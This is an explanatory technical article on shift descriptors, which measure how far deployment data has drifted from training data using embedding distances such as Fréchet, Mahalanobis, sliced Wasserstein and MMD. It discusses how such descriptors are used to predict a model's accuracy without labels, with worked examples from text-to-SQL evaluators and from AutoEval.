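# Shift descriptors: measuring how far deployment data has moved from training data, and predicting the loss of accuracy

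## Data shift, embeddings and accuracy without labels

A shift descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises how the data a machine-learning model receives in use differs from its training data. Engineers compute it without knowing the correct answers for the new data, mostly to estimate how often the model will be right.

Suppose a company has a text-to-SQL model, which turns questions in plain English into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The company wants to use the model on a new database that was not part of its training. If an employee asks which ten products lost the most revenue last year, the model will write a query that looks sensible whether or not it is right. Nobody has written and checked correct queries for this database, so nobody can count the mistakes. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models*,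 explain why such checked answers, called labels, are so often missing. An expert has to draft, run and debug each query, privacy rules may keep annotators away from the data, and the structure of a database can change faster than people can label it. The company can release the model without a reliable estimate of its accuracy, or hold it back and pay for labels.

Published test scores are a poor guide to how accurate a system will be on a company's own data. Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, report that their system answered 94.15% of 547 tasks on a public test of business databases. On the 18 tasks native to the Snowflake database platform, it got 10 right (55.6%), though 18 tasks are too few to conclude much from. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, built 1,066 questions from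 real business records. Most of the questions require knowledge of internal company rules, and the best of the eight systems they ran scored 15.9%, even with a document explaining the rules. Both teams counted a query as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query, a measure called execution accuracy. The two teams' scores are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues' system relies on a hand-written description of each database.

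The company does have unlabelled questions for the new database, called the target workload. It may also have the model's training data, or a sample that stands in for it, called the source sample. The methods that follow are attempts to estimate the model's accuracy by comparing the two.

### Kinds of shift

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer, $p$ denotes probabilities in the source data, and $q$ denotes probabilities in the target data.

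In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied only to cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

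Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. That is, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, a disease becomes more common, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the definitions side by side and calls the difference between label shift and covariate shift subtle. When more patients are ill, the mix of symptoms at the clinic also changes, so label shift can look like covariate shift.

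With concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. In the company's case, the same question about revenue in fiscal year 2025 needs a different query depending on whether the fiscal year starts in January or April.

Concept shift is especially hard to detect without labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight. The images stay the same, so inspecting them cannot reveal the change, yet a classifier that was perfect is now always wrong. Milder versions occur in business databases. Liao and colleagues asked human experts to write queries for 212 of their questions. The experts got 33.5% right when given only the question and the database layout, and 84.0% when also given short notes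 on the relevant business rules. The question and layout therefore lacked much of the information needed to write a correct query.

Estimating accuracy without labels therefore requires an assumption. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual one is that $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed. Importance weighting, an old statistical method, uses this assumption to estimate target accuracy from labelled source data, without any target labels. Suppose the model gets 90% of short questions right and 50% of long ones, and long questions make up 10% of the source data, so its source accuracy is 86%. If long questions make up 40% of the target workload, the method gives each labelled long question four times its old weight, reduces the weight of the short ones to match, and estimates an accuracy of 74%. This works only if the source data contains some of every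 kind of question in the target workload, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. A new database is likely to bring new kinds of question. Questions also differ in far more than length, and weighting over thousands of features at once is hard. Shift descriptors replace the weighting with a cruder summary of how far the data has moved.

### Embeddings, logits and confidence

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it, and passes a new list to the next layer. An embedding is the list from a chosen layer, used as a vector that represents the input. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the language models that Pham and colleagues studied, this vector has 8,192 numbers. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so researchers often average these vectors to get one for the whole input, a step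 they call pooling.

Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to have nearby embeddings. A thousand training questions form one cloud of points and a thousand questions for the new database form another, so we can ask how far apart the clouds are and whether they have the same shape.

A classifier's last layer returns a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities, so softmax loses some of the information in the logits. A text-to-SQL model repeats this calculation for every token it writes,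 over all the tokens it could write next, so a single query produces many sets of probabilities.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, its answers at 0.67 confidence are right 67% of the time. Such a model's average confidence over a dataset estimates its accuracy on that dataset without any labels. But Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* that many calibration methods have trouble keeping confidence in line with accuracy once the data shifts.

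A frozen encoder is a separate network used only to turn data into embeddings. Someone else trained it on other data, and nobody updates it afterwards. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a common choice for text. The encoder needs only the text of the questions or of the model's answers, so it works even when the company cannot access the internals of the model it is testing.

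That makes three places from which to read a descriptor:

- **The model's hidden layers.** The company runs the source sample and the target workload through the text-to-SQL model and compares the two clouds of embeddings. Pham and colleagues do this in their system FusionSQL, with averaged embeddings from the last layer.
- **The model's output.** Deng and colleagues stack the softmax probabilities for a whole dataset into a table with one row per input and one column per class. They then summarise the table, for example by the average confidence or by how evenly the predictions spread over the classes.
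- **A separate frozen encoder.** Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, whose system is called MetaEvaluator, prefer hidden layers but switch to an encoder such as BERT when the model returns nothing except text.

How much access the company has to the model decides which of these it can use.

### From descriptor to estimated accuracy

FusionSQL and MetaEvaluator share a scheme with two steps, and many other methods fit it with little forcing. Let $\phi_S$ stand for the numbers read from the source sample and $\phi_T$ for the numbers read from the target workload. Then

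$$\Delta = h(\phi_T, \phi_S), \qquad \widehat{M} = g_\theta(\Delta).$$

The fixed function $h$ compares the two sets of numbers and returns the shift descriptor $\Delta$. The evaluator $g$, a small regression model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, turns the descriptor into an estimated accuracy $\widehat{M}$. The true accuracy $M^*$ is the share of correct answers on the target workload, which the company could calculate only if it had the labels.

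In a very simple version, $h$ subtracts the model's average confidence on the source sample from its average confidence on the target workload. If these are 0.90 and 0.80, $\Delta$ is −0.10. The evaluator could be a straight line such as $\widehat{M} = 88 + 120\Delta$, which gives an estimate of 76%. In FusionSQL, $h$ measures three kinds of distance between sets of embeddings, and $g$ is a small neural network. The output of $h$ is still short. In one illustration, for a move from the public benchmark Spider to another called BIRD, Pham and colleagues give the three distances as 0.88, 3.15 and 0.31.

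The 88 and the 120 come from fitting the evaluator to many datasets that do have labels. Engineers run the model on each dataset $j$ and record the descriptor $\Delta_j$ and the accuracy $a_j$ that the model achieved. They then choose $\theta$ to make the sum of the squared gaps between $g_\theta(\Delta_j)$ and $a_j$ as small as possible. So the method is "label-free" only for the target workload. It still needs labels for the other datasets, where they are easier to get (FusionSQL and MetaEvaluator both generate theirs artificially), and it relies on descriptor and accuracy being related in much the same way on the company's database as on those datasets.

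The scheme also inherits the problem with concept shift. Two companies may have the same questions and the same database layout, but start their fiscal years in different months, one in January and the other in April. The model produces the same embeddings and outputs for both, so $h$ returns the same $\Delta$ and $g$ returns the same estimate, even though the true accuracies may be far apart. A better $g$ cannot fix this, because its input is the same for both companies.

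### Detecting shift, flagging inputs, estimating accuracy

Estimating accuracy is easy to confuse with two neighbouring tasks, partly because all three can start from the same numbers.

Shift detection means deciding whether the data has changed at all. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat it as a two-sample test. They start from the hypothesis that source and target inputs come from the same distribution, and reject it if a difference as large as the one observed would have a probability below 5% if the hypothesis were true. The company with a new database already knows that its data has almost certainly changed. Detecting a change also doesn't show that it is harmful, and Rabanser and colleagues stress that distributions shift constantly in practice, often benignly. Statistical tests also become more sensitive as samples grow, so with enough data they detect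 even trivial differences.

Out-of-distribution detection flags single unusual inputs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the detection methods as computing a score from a trained classifier to determine whether a sample deviates from the training distribution. The usual purpose is to withhold the model's answer. For example, if a model trained only on retail data receives a question about ship leases, the question might go to a human analyst instead. Tests on whole datasets cannot replace this kind of detection. Rabanser and colleagues state that theirs cannot determine whether a given sample is in or out of distribution.

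Accuracy estimation produces one percentage for a whole dataset. An estimate of 70% doesn't identify which 30% of the answers are wrong, but it is the relevant number for deciding whether to release the model.

Softmax probabilities can serve all three purposes. A threshold on confidence flags unusual inputs, a two-sample test on the probabilities detects a shift, and the average confidence over a dataset gives a rough first estimate of the model's accuracy on it. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, so a paper that reports excellent shift detection may offer no evidence that its method can estimate accuracy.

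### Estimation error and correlation

Researchers judge accuracy estimates in two main ways. One is the estimation error, or MAE (mean absolute error): over $N$ datasets,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left|\widehat{M}_j - M^*_j\right|.$$

MAE is measured in percentage points. If the estimated accuracy on a dataset is 70% and the true accuracy is 75%, the error is 5 points. Because MAE is an average over datasets, it can hide a large error on one of them. For example, four perfect estimates and one that is 20 points off give an MAE of only 4 points.

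The other measure is correlation, which shows whether the estimates rise and fall with the true accuracies. Deng and colleagues use three versions. Pearson's $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ has the same range but uses only rank order. $R^2$ runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted straight line accounts for. Correlation has the advantage of working on a raw descriptor, before anyone has fitted an evaluator. A distance of 3.15 is not a percentage, so it has no error in percentage points, but distances can still correlate with accuracy (negatively, if larger distances go with lower accuracy).

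The two yardsticks can disagree completely. Take five datasets:

| Dataset | True accuracy (%) | Estimated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 75 |
| D | 50 | 65 |
| E | 40 | 55 |

The correlation is 1 by all three versions, but every estimate is 15 points too high. A company that requires 75% accuracy before release would approve the model for dataset C, where it is wrong 40% of the time. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* similarly warns that the scores two people give medical images can be perfectly correlated even when their agreement is low.

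An estimator can also have a low MAE but a poor correlation. If the true accuracies are 60, 61 and 62 and the estimates are 62, 61 and 60, the MAE is 1.3 points and the correlation is −1. Real results can show a milder form of this. In the FusionSQL experiments, Pham and colleagues report an MAE below 6 points and correlations between estimated and true accuracy of 0.53 to 0.70. Such estimates may be good enough for a decision about one database, but they are much less suited to ranking several databases by how well the model will do on them.

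### Four views

Views differ on where the numbers in a descriptor should come from. Some hold that the hidden layers are the best source because they record how the model itself represents the new inputs. Those who favour the output distribution reply that accuracy depends on the model's answers, so it is natural to measure those answers and their probabilities. The case for a frozen encoder is that the same encoder can be used to measure shift for every model, including models that nobody outside the vendor can open. Sceptics argue that measured shift carries little information about harm whichever source is used, since accuracy can stay the same after a large shift in the data or fall severely after a very small one.

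## Measuring distance between hidden-layer embeddings

Every layer of a classifier after the chosen hidden layer works only from that layer's embedding, so two photographs with the same embedding get the same label. Training adjusts these later layers until they mostly give correct answers for the training data's embeddings, but it does not correct their answers for embeddings far from those. So the farther the deployment data's embeddings are from the training data's, the more mistakes the model should make.

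Distance between embeddings is a better guide to loss of accuracy than distance between raw inputs, because it should mostly reflect differences that affect the model's answers. For example, shifting a photograph of a cat by one pixel changes almost every pixel value but not the correct label. A well-trained network gives both versions nearly the same embedding, because small shifts didn't change the correct label in training.

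### Error bounds from domain adaptation

Some theory points the same way. Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution (the source domain) and then work on another (the target domain). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on how often a yes/no classifier will be wrong in the target domain. Take a classifier $h$ from some family $\mathcal{H}$, for example all linear classifiers on a given set of embeddings, and write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error rates in the two domains. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

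$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right].$$

Two classifiers in the family may disagree more often on one domain than on the other. The distance $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between source and target in the disagreement rate of any such pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two domains.

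To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best classifier. On target data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, their disagreement rate is at most $d/2$ higher on target data than on source data. On source data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

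Unlabelled data is enough to estimate $d$, which depends only on how often classifiers disagree. Estimating the source error requires source labels, which usually exist. But $\lambda$ includes errors in the target domain, so it can't be estimated from unlabelled data alone. Suppose the source error is 10%, half of $d$ is 15 points and $\lambda$ is 5 points. The target error is then at most 30%. If $\lambda$ were 40 points, the limit would be 65%, but the unlabelled data could be the same. In the earlier example where "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight, $d$ is zero because the images have not changed. But the swap reverses whether each prediction is correct, so every classifier's source and target error rates add up to 100%. $\lambda$ is therefore 100%, and the bound places no limit on the target error.

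*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds across the literature combine a source error, a divergence between the inputs, and a last term that can stay large even when the divergence is zero. Attempts to remove $\lambda$ tend to replace it with another quantity that depends on labels. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) traces $\lambda$ to the use of $h^*$ as an intermediate step in the proof, and describes how to use the true labelling rules of the two domains instead. The new bound contains the error that one domain's rule would make in the other domain, and measuring that error still requires labels from both.

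$\lambda$ may not be as small as researchers often assume. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites earlier work that found it much higher on features from a network trained to make source and target data look alike than on features from an ordinary pretrained network. The training had brought the two sets of features together, presumably by discarding information that the task needed. This weakens the case for using hidden layers, because the network discards a lot of information on the way to the last layer, and some of it may be what distinguishes the new data from the old.

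The bound is also only an upper limit, so the loss of accuracy can be small even when the distance is large. It holds for one particular divergence, which is not among the popular distances below. The theory therefore gives a reason to look for a relationship between distance and accuracy, but experiments are needed to measure how strong it is.

### Fréchet distance

Imagine moving every point of the source cloud until the cloud matches the target. If both clouds are bell-shaped and one-dimensional, the cheapest way is to slide the centre from $\mu_S$ to $\mu_T$ and stretch the spread from $\sigma_S$ to $\sigma_T$. A point that starts $z$ standard deviations from the centre then moves by $(\mu_T - \mu_S) + z(\sigma_T - \sigma_S)$. Since $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared move is $(\mu_T - \mu_S)^2 + (\sigma_T - \sigma_S)^2$. The Fréchet distance is the same quantity in many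 dimensions:

$$F = \lVert \mu_T - \mu_S \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For the 8,192-number embeddings of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each covariance matrix has about 33.6 million distinct entries, far more than a few thousand questions can pin down. The diagonal version ignores how coordinates vary together and keeps only the 8,192 variances:

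$$F_{\text{diag}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left[(\mu_{T,i} - \mu_{S,i})^2 + (\sigma_{T,i} - \sigma_{S,i})^2\right].$$

This is cheap and fairly stable, but it can miss a large change. Take two coordinates that each have variance 1 in both samples. If their correlation is 0.9 in the source and −0.9 in the target, the diagonal distance is 0 and the full one is about 2.26. (The full distance is never smaller than the diagonal one.)

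Even the full formula depends only on means and covariances. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with FID, a standard score for image generators, which is the Fréchet distance between features from the image-recognition network Inception. Chen started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of real photographs. The results still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, while 512 held-out real photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better).

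The Fréchet distance also doesn't indicate whether the target is narrower or wider than the source. If the source has a standard deviation of 1, targets with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 are both at distance 0.25. The second target reaches beyond the training data and the first does not, and this difference could matter a great deal for accuracy.

### Mahalanobis deviation

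The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a single point is, relative to the spread of the source sample. Pham and colleagues use a diagonal version in FusionSQL. For each target embedding $t_j$ they compute

$$r_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left(\frac{t_{j,i} - \mu_{S,i}}{\sigma_{S,i}}\right)^2}$$

and then take the mean and standard deviation of $r_j$ over the target workload. Dividing by $\sigma_{S,i}$ puts every coordinate on the scale of its usual variation. A gap of 3 counts as one unit where the source standard deviation is 3, and as 30 units where it is 0.1. A few strange questions with very large $r_j$ raise both summaries, so Pham and colleagues treat this descriptor as a measure of rare, failure-prone cases.

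The scaling has a cost. If a coordinate hardly varies in the source sample, a trivial change in it can dominate the total. The descriptor also needs a baseline, because $r_j$ is not zero when nothing has changed. The root mean square of $r_j$ is

$$r_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\sigma_{T,i}^2 + (\mu_{T,i} - \mu_{S,i})^2}{\sigma_{S,i}^2}},$$

which equals $\sqrt{D}$ for the source compared with itself: 2 in four dimensions, about 90.5 in 8,192. A target cloud that shrinks towards the source's centre scores below this baseline. Unlike the Fréchet distance, then, this measure does distinguish a narrower workload from a wider one. But anyone who expects a larger shift to give a larger number will read a strong contraction as no shift at all.

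### A worked example

Pham and colleagues report enough numbers to apply both formulas. They took 450 last-layer embeddings from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and reduced them to four dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. Their two transfers are from Spider to BIRD and from BIRD to WikiSQL, a benchmark in which every database is a single table.

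| Sample | Means | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| Spider (source) | 0.12, 0.02, −0.05, 0.01 | 4.90, 0.95, 0.62, 0.41 |
| BIRD (target) | 0.05, 0.34, −0.03, 0.06 | 4.65, 2.70, 0.76, 0.52 |
| BIRD (source) | 0.06, 0.31, −0.02, 0.05 | 4.70, 2.60, 0.74, 0.50 |
| WikiSQL (target) | −0.02, 0.04, 0.01, −0.02 | 1.05, 0.20, 0.14, 0.11 |

For Spider to BIRD, the means differ by −0.07, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.05, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.110. The squared differences between the standard deviations are 0.003, 0.447, 0.007 and 0.007, which add up to 0.464. The diagonal Fréchet distance is the sum of the two totals, 0.574. About 96% of it comes from the second coordinate, where BIRD has a different mean and a much larger spread. The same steps for BIRD to WikiSQL give 0.085 for the means and 3.042 for the standard deviations.

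| Measure | Spider → BIRD | BIRD → WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Diagonal Fréchet, standard formula | 0.57 | 3.13 |
| Fréchet descriptor as printed | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| $r_{\text{rms}}$ (2.00 for no shift) | 2.53 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis descriptor as printed | 3.15 | 2.40 |

The distance between means is nearly the same for the two transfers, although the clouds change in very different ways. Pham and colleagues make the same point. The standard Fréchet distance is more than five times as large for BIRD to WikiSQL as for the other transfer, almost entirely because the cloud contracts. The two transfers also have $r_{\text{rms}}$ values on opposite sides of the baseline. WikiSQL is the simplest benchmark in the paper, so a contraction towards it may well be a move to easier questions, which would appear only as a large shift if we used the Fréchet distance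 alone.

The printed values do not match the standard formulas. Pham and colleagues say their Fréchet descriptor includes the squared mean shift and some variance-ratio terms, which they do not specify. They cannot simply have added a positive amount to the standard distance, because the printed value of 2.10 is less than the standard 3.13. The Mahalanobis values are also puzzling, because an average can never exceed the root mean square, so the average deviations for these figures are at most 2.53 and 0.87. An evaluator can still learn a useful relationship if the same code computes the descriptor every time, but an engineer who reimplements the method from the paper should not expect to reproduce its numbers.

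### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance also measures how far one cloud must move to match another, but it doesn't assume that the clouds are bell-shaped. In one dimension, pairing points by rank gives the smallest mean squared move. Suppose the source values are 1, 2 and 6 and the target values are 8, 2 and 5. Sorting the target gives 2, 5 and 8, so the moves are 1, 3 and 2. The mean of their squares is 4.67, and the distance is the square root of that, 2.16.

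Pairing thousands of points in thousands of dimensions is much more expensive, because there is no single order to sort them in. The sliced version therefore turns the problem back into many one-dimensional ones. Choose a direction, project every embedding onto it, sort the two lists of projections and compute the distance between them. After repeating this for $L$ directions, take the average:

$$SW = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s^{(\ell)}_{(i)} - t^{(\ell)}_{(i)}\right)^2},$$

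where $s^{(\ell)}_{(i)}$ and $t^{(\ell)}_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest projections onto direction $\ell$. If the samples differ in size, one compares matching percentiles instead.

The sliced Wasserstein distance can detect changes of shape that leave means and covariances alone, such as one clump splitting into two. If a quantity changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in embedding space, its averages over two clouds of embeddings differ by at most $K$ times the full Wasserstein distance between them. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound the gap between a model's loss on a sample and its loss on the whole population. To use it for shifted data, one would have to assume that the correct answers for a given embedding stay the same, so the guarantee would again not cover concept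 shift. Yu and colleagues also note that $K$ is hard to estimate for deep networks. The sliced distance is never larger than the full one, so a small sliced distance does not guarantee a small change in loss.

In high dimensions, a large shift confined to a few directions can barely change the average that slicing computes over random projections. If the target cloud moves by one unit along a single direction in 8,192-dimensional space, its projection onto a random direction typically moves by about 0.01.

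### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities between pairs of points. A kernel $k(x, y)$ assigns each pair a similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2 / 2b^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly it falls. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(s,s') + \mathbb{E}\,k(t,t') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(s,t),$$

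where $s, s'$ are two points from the source and $t, t'$ two from the target. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the source, 0.5 within the target and 0.4 between them, the squared MMD is 0.3. If the samples come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

With unlimited data, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can detect any difference. With a few hundred points, the result depends heavily on the kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, took real embeddings of music, audio and images and changed them in known ways. The changes included a shift of the mean and a rotation, which keeps the mean and the total variance but alters which coordinates vary together. They set the strengths so that the rotated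 embeddings were at least as far from the originals, in Wasserstein distance, as the shifted ones.

With 780 points per side, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was the median distance between points, a widely used default. It detected the mean shift in all 20 runs in every embedding space, but the rotation in at most 4 of 20. A cubic polynomial kernel, the default in another popular metric, did no better on rotations and also missed most contractions. They explain the Gaussian result by expanding the squared MMD. When the bandwidth $b$ is large, the squared MMD is approximately $\lVert \mu_T - \mu_S \rVert^2 / b^2$, and differences in covariance contribute only much smaller terms.

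Narrower bandwidths helped. With $b^2$ set to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the median squared distance, the test detected the rotation in 18 to 20 of 20 runs on music and audio. At 0.01 times the median, it usually missed even the mean shift. On image embeddings, no Gaussian bandwidth worked well at this sample size, but a kernel based on the sum of absolute differences did. The experiments tested detection and did not directly measure accuracy. They still matter for shift descriptors because the rotation moved both default scores by less than one standard deviation of their ordinary sampling noise, which is too small a change for an evaluator to learn much from.

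### A classifier that separates source from target

The last measure asks how easily another model can tell the two samples apart. Label every source embedding 0 and every target embedding 1, train a classifier to predict which is which, and let $e$ be its error rate on equal numbers of each. The distance is

$$d_{\mathcal{A}} = 2(1 - 2e).$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin toss ($e = 0.5$) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is perfect. This measure is the closest to the theory, since the distance in the 2010 bound has the same form but uses a richer family of classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues warn in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, that the practical version does not give a valid bound. Finding the best separating classifier is computationally intractable, and a worse one makes the distance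 look smaller than it is.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful when comparing distances across representations. The team trained a part-of-speech tagger on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three word representations.

| Representation | Distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Original features (3 million) | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 56.1% |
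| Learned projection to 200 dimensions | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to distinguish, but it also scrambled information the tagger needed, and training error rose along with target error. Two nearly equal distances corresponded to errors of 21.6% and 56.1%. So the model with the smaller distance is not necessarily more accurate. It is safer to keep the model and layer fixed and compare only datasets.

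Saturation is the other difficulty. A new database has its own table names and vocabulary, so a classifier may separate its questions from the training data perfectly, however accurately the model answers them. Every new database would then score close to 2. High dimensions make this worse, because a linear classifier can almost always separate 450 source points from 450 target points in 8,192 dimensions, even if both samples come from the same distribution. The error rate must therefore come from points held out from the classifier's training.

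### From distance to accuracy: Deng and Zheng's method

By 2020 the field had several distances and a loose theoretical reason to expect them to track accuracy. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021, built on this with AutoEval, a method for predicting accuracy. Like FusionSQL, AutoEval computes a descriptor and then applies a regression, but in its simplest form the descriptor is only the Fréchet distance.

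Few labelled datasets have the same classes but different kinds of shift, so Deng and Zheng made their own. They started with one labelled set of images from the same distribution as the training data. For each new dataset, they cut out the objects, pasted them onto a patch from a random photograph, and applied three of six changes, such as rotation, brightness and sharpness. They could reuse the original labels because these changes don't alter an object's class. This gave them 3,000 datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of natural images in 12 classes.

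They then computed the full Fréchet distance between each dataset and the training data, using the classifier's penultimate layer. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and natural images. The first estimator was a straight line fitted to the distance and accuracy values. The second was a small neural network that took as input the Fréchet distance, the dataset's mean vector and a compressed version of its covariance matrix. They tested both on five real datasets not used in the fitting.

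| Real test set | True accuracy (%) | Line on Fréchet distance (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The MAE over these five is 7.3 points for the line and 2.1 for the network. The line predicts too low an accuracy on Caltech because the Fréchet distance is large. Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which make them easy to classify but unlike the cluttered training images. The network also received the mean and covariance, and Deng and Zheng suggest that it had learned from synthetic datasets with similarly simple backgrounds to give less weight to a large distance. This is a good reason to give an evaluator more than one number, as later systems such as FusionSQL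 do.

Five datasets are too few to establish how large the errors usually are. The −0.91 comes only from synthetic datasets made by applying similar edits to a single starting set, and real data can change in many other ways. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method assumes the synthetic changes approximate the real ones, and that it would still return an estimate, a clearly wrong one, for a dataset with entirely different classes.

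However, the straight line has only two parameters and worked well with as few as 50 datasets, while the neural network needed many more datasets and more images in each.

### Choosing a layer and a pooling method

Deng and Zheng used the penultimate layer, and Pham and colleagues used the last. Late layers are the natural choice for keeping what matters for the answer and discarding the rest. Yu and colleagues found a little evidence for this in ResNet-152, an image classifier. At each of 13 layers, they correlated the Wasserstein distance between validation and test embeddings with the model's generalization error, which is how much worse it does on test data. The correlation was fairly weak in the early layers, grew with depth and rose sharply after layer 140. However, both samples came from the same dataset, so the result is about sampling differences and may not carry over to shifted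 data. An engineer with spare labelled datasets can try several layers and keep the one whose distances best predict accuracy.

With a language model, one must also choose how to pool the token vectors. FusionSQL averages them. The input to a text-to-SQL model includes a description of the database, which can be far longer than the question. If the description has 2,000 tokens and the question has 20, and the average covers both, the description gets 99% of the weight. All questions about one database will then have similar embeddings. Even a workload of highly varied questions about a single new database could look like a tight cluster next to training data that covers hundreds of databases.

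The alternative is to keep only the last token's vector, which in most language models can include information from all the tokens before it. Pham and colleagues tried this for older text-to-SQL systems that have no neural network, passing the systems' inputs and outputs through Qwen2.5-72B. On Spider, the MAE was 12.8 points, compared with 8.3 using BERT encodings. They attribute the larger error to the last-token embeddings being highly sensitive to prompt format and the surface form of the SQL. But the two versions used different encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

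### Sample size

Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so most of these distances are above zero even when the distribution hasn't shifted. This excess shrinks as the samples get larger. Chen compared real images with other real images from the same collection and got a Fréchet distance of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. An evaluator trained on large datasets would therefore rate a small target workload as heavily shifted even when it isn't.

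The remedy is to keep the sample size fixed. If the company has 300 questions for its new database, it should also draw 300 from each dataset used to fit the evaluator. It can find the baseline by splitting the source sample in two and measuring the distance between the halves, where the half that stands in for the target also has 300 questions. A target distance close to this baseline is no evidence of a shift.

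How fast the excess shrinks with more data depends on the measure. Yu and colleagues use the result that the sampling error of the full Wasserstein distance falls roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data varies. With $d = 10$, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Slicing avoids most of this problem because each comparison is one-dimensional. The full Fréchet distance is hard to estimate with fewer samples than dimensions, which is one reason to use the diagonal version or reduce the dimensions first. For MMD, more data can make up for the default bandwidth's low sensitivity. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's tests on image embeddings, the median bandwidth detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 points per side and in every run with 10,000.

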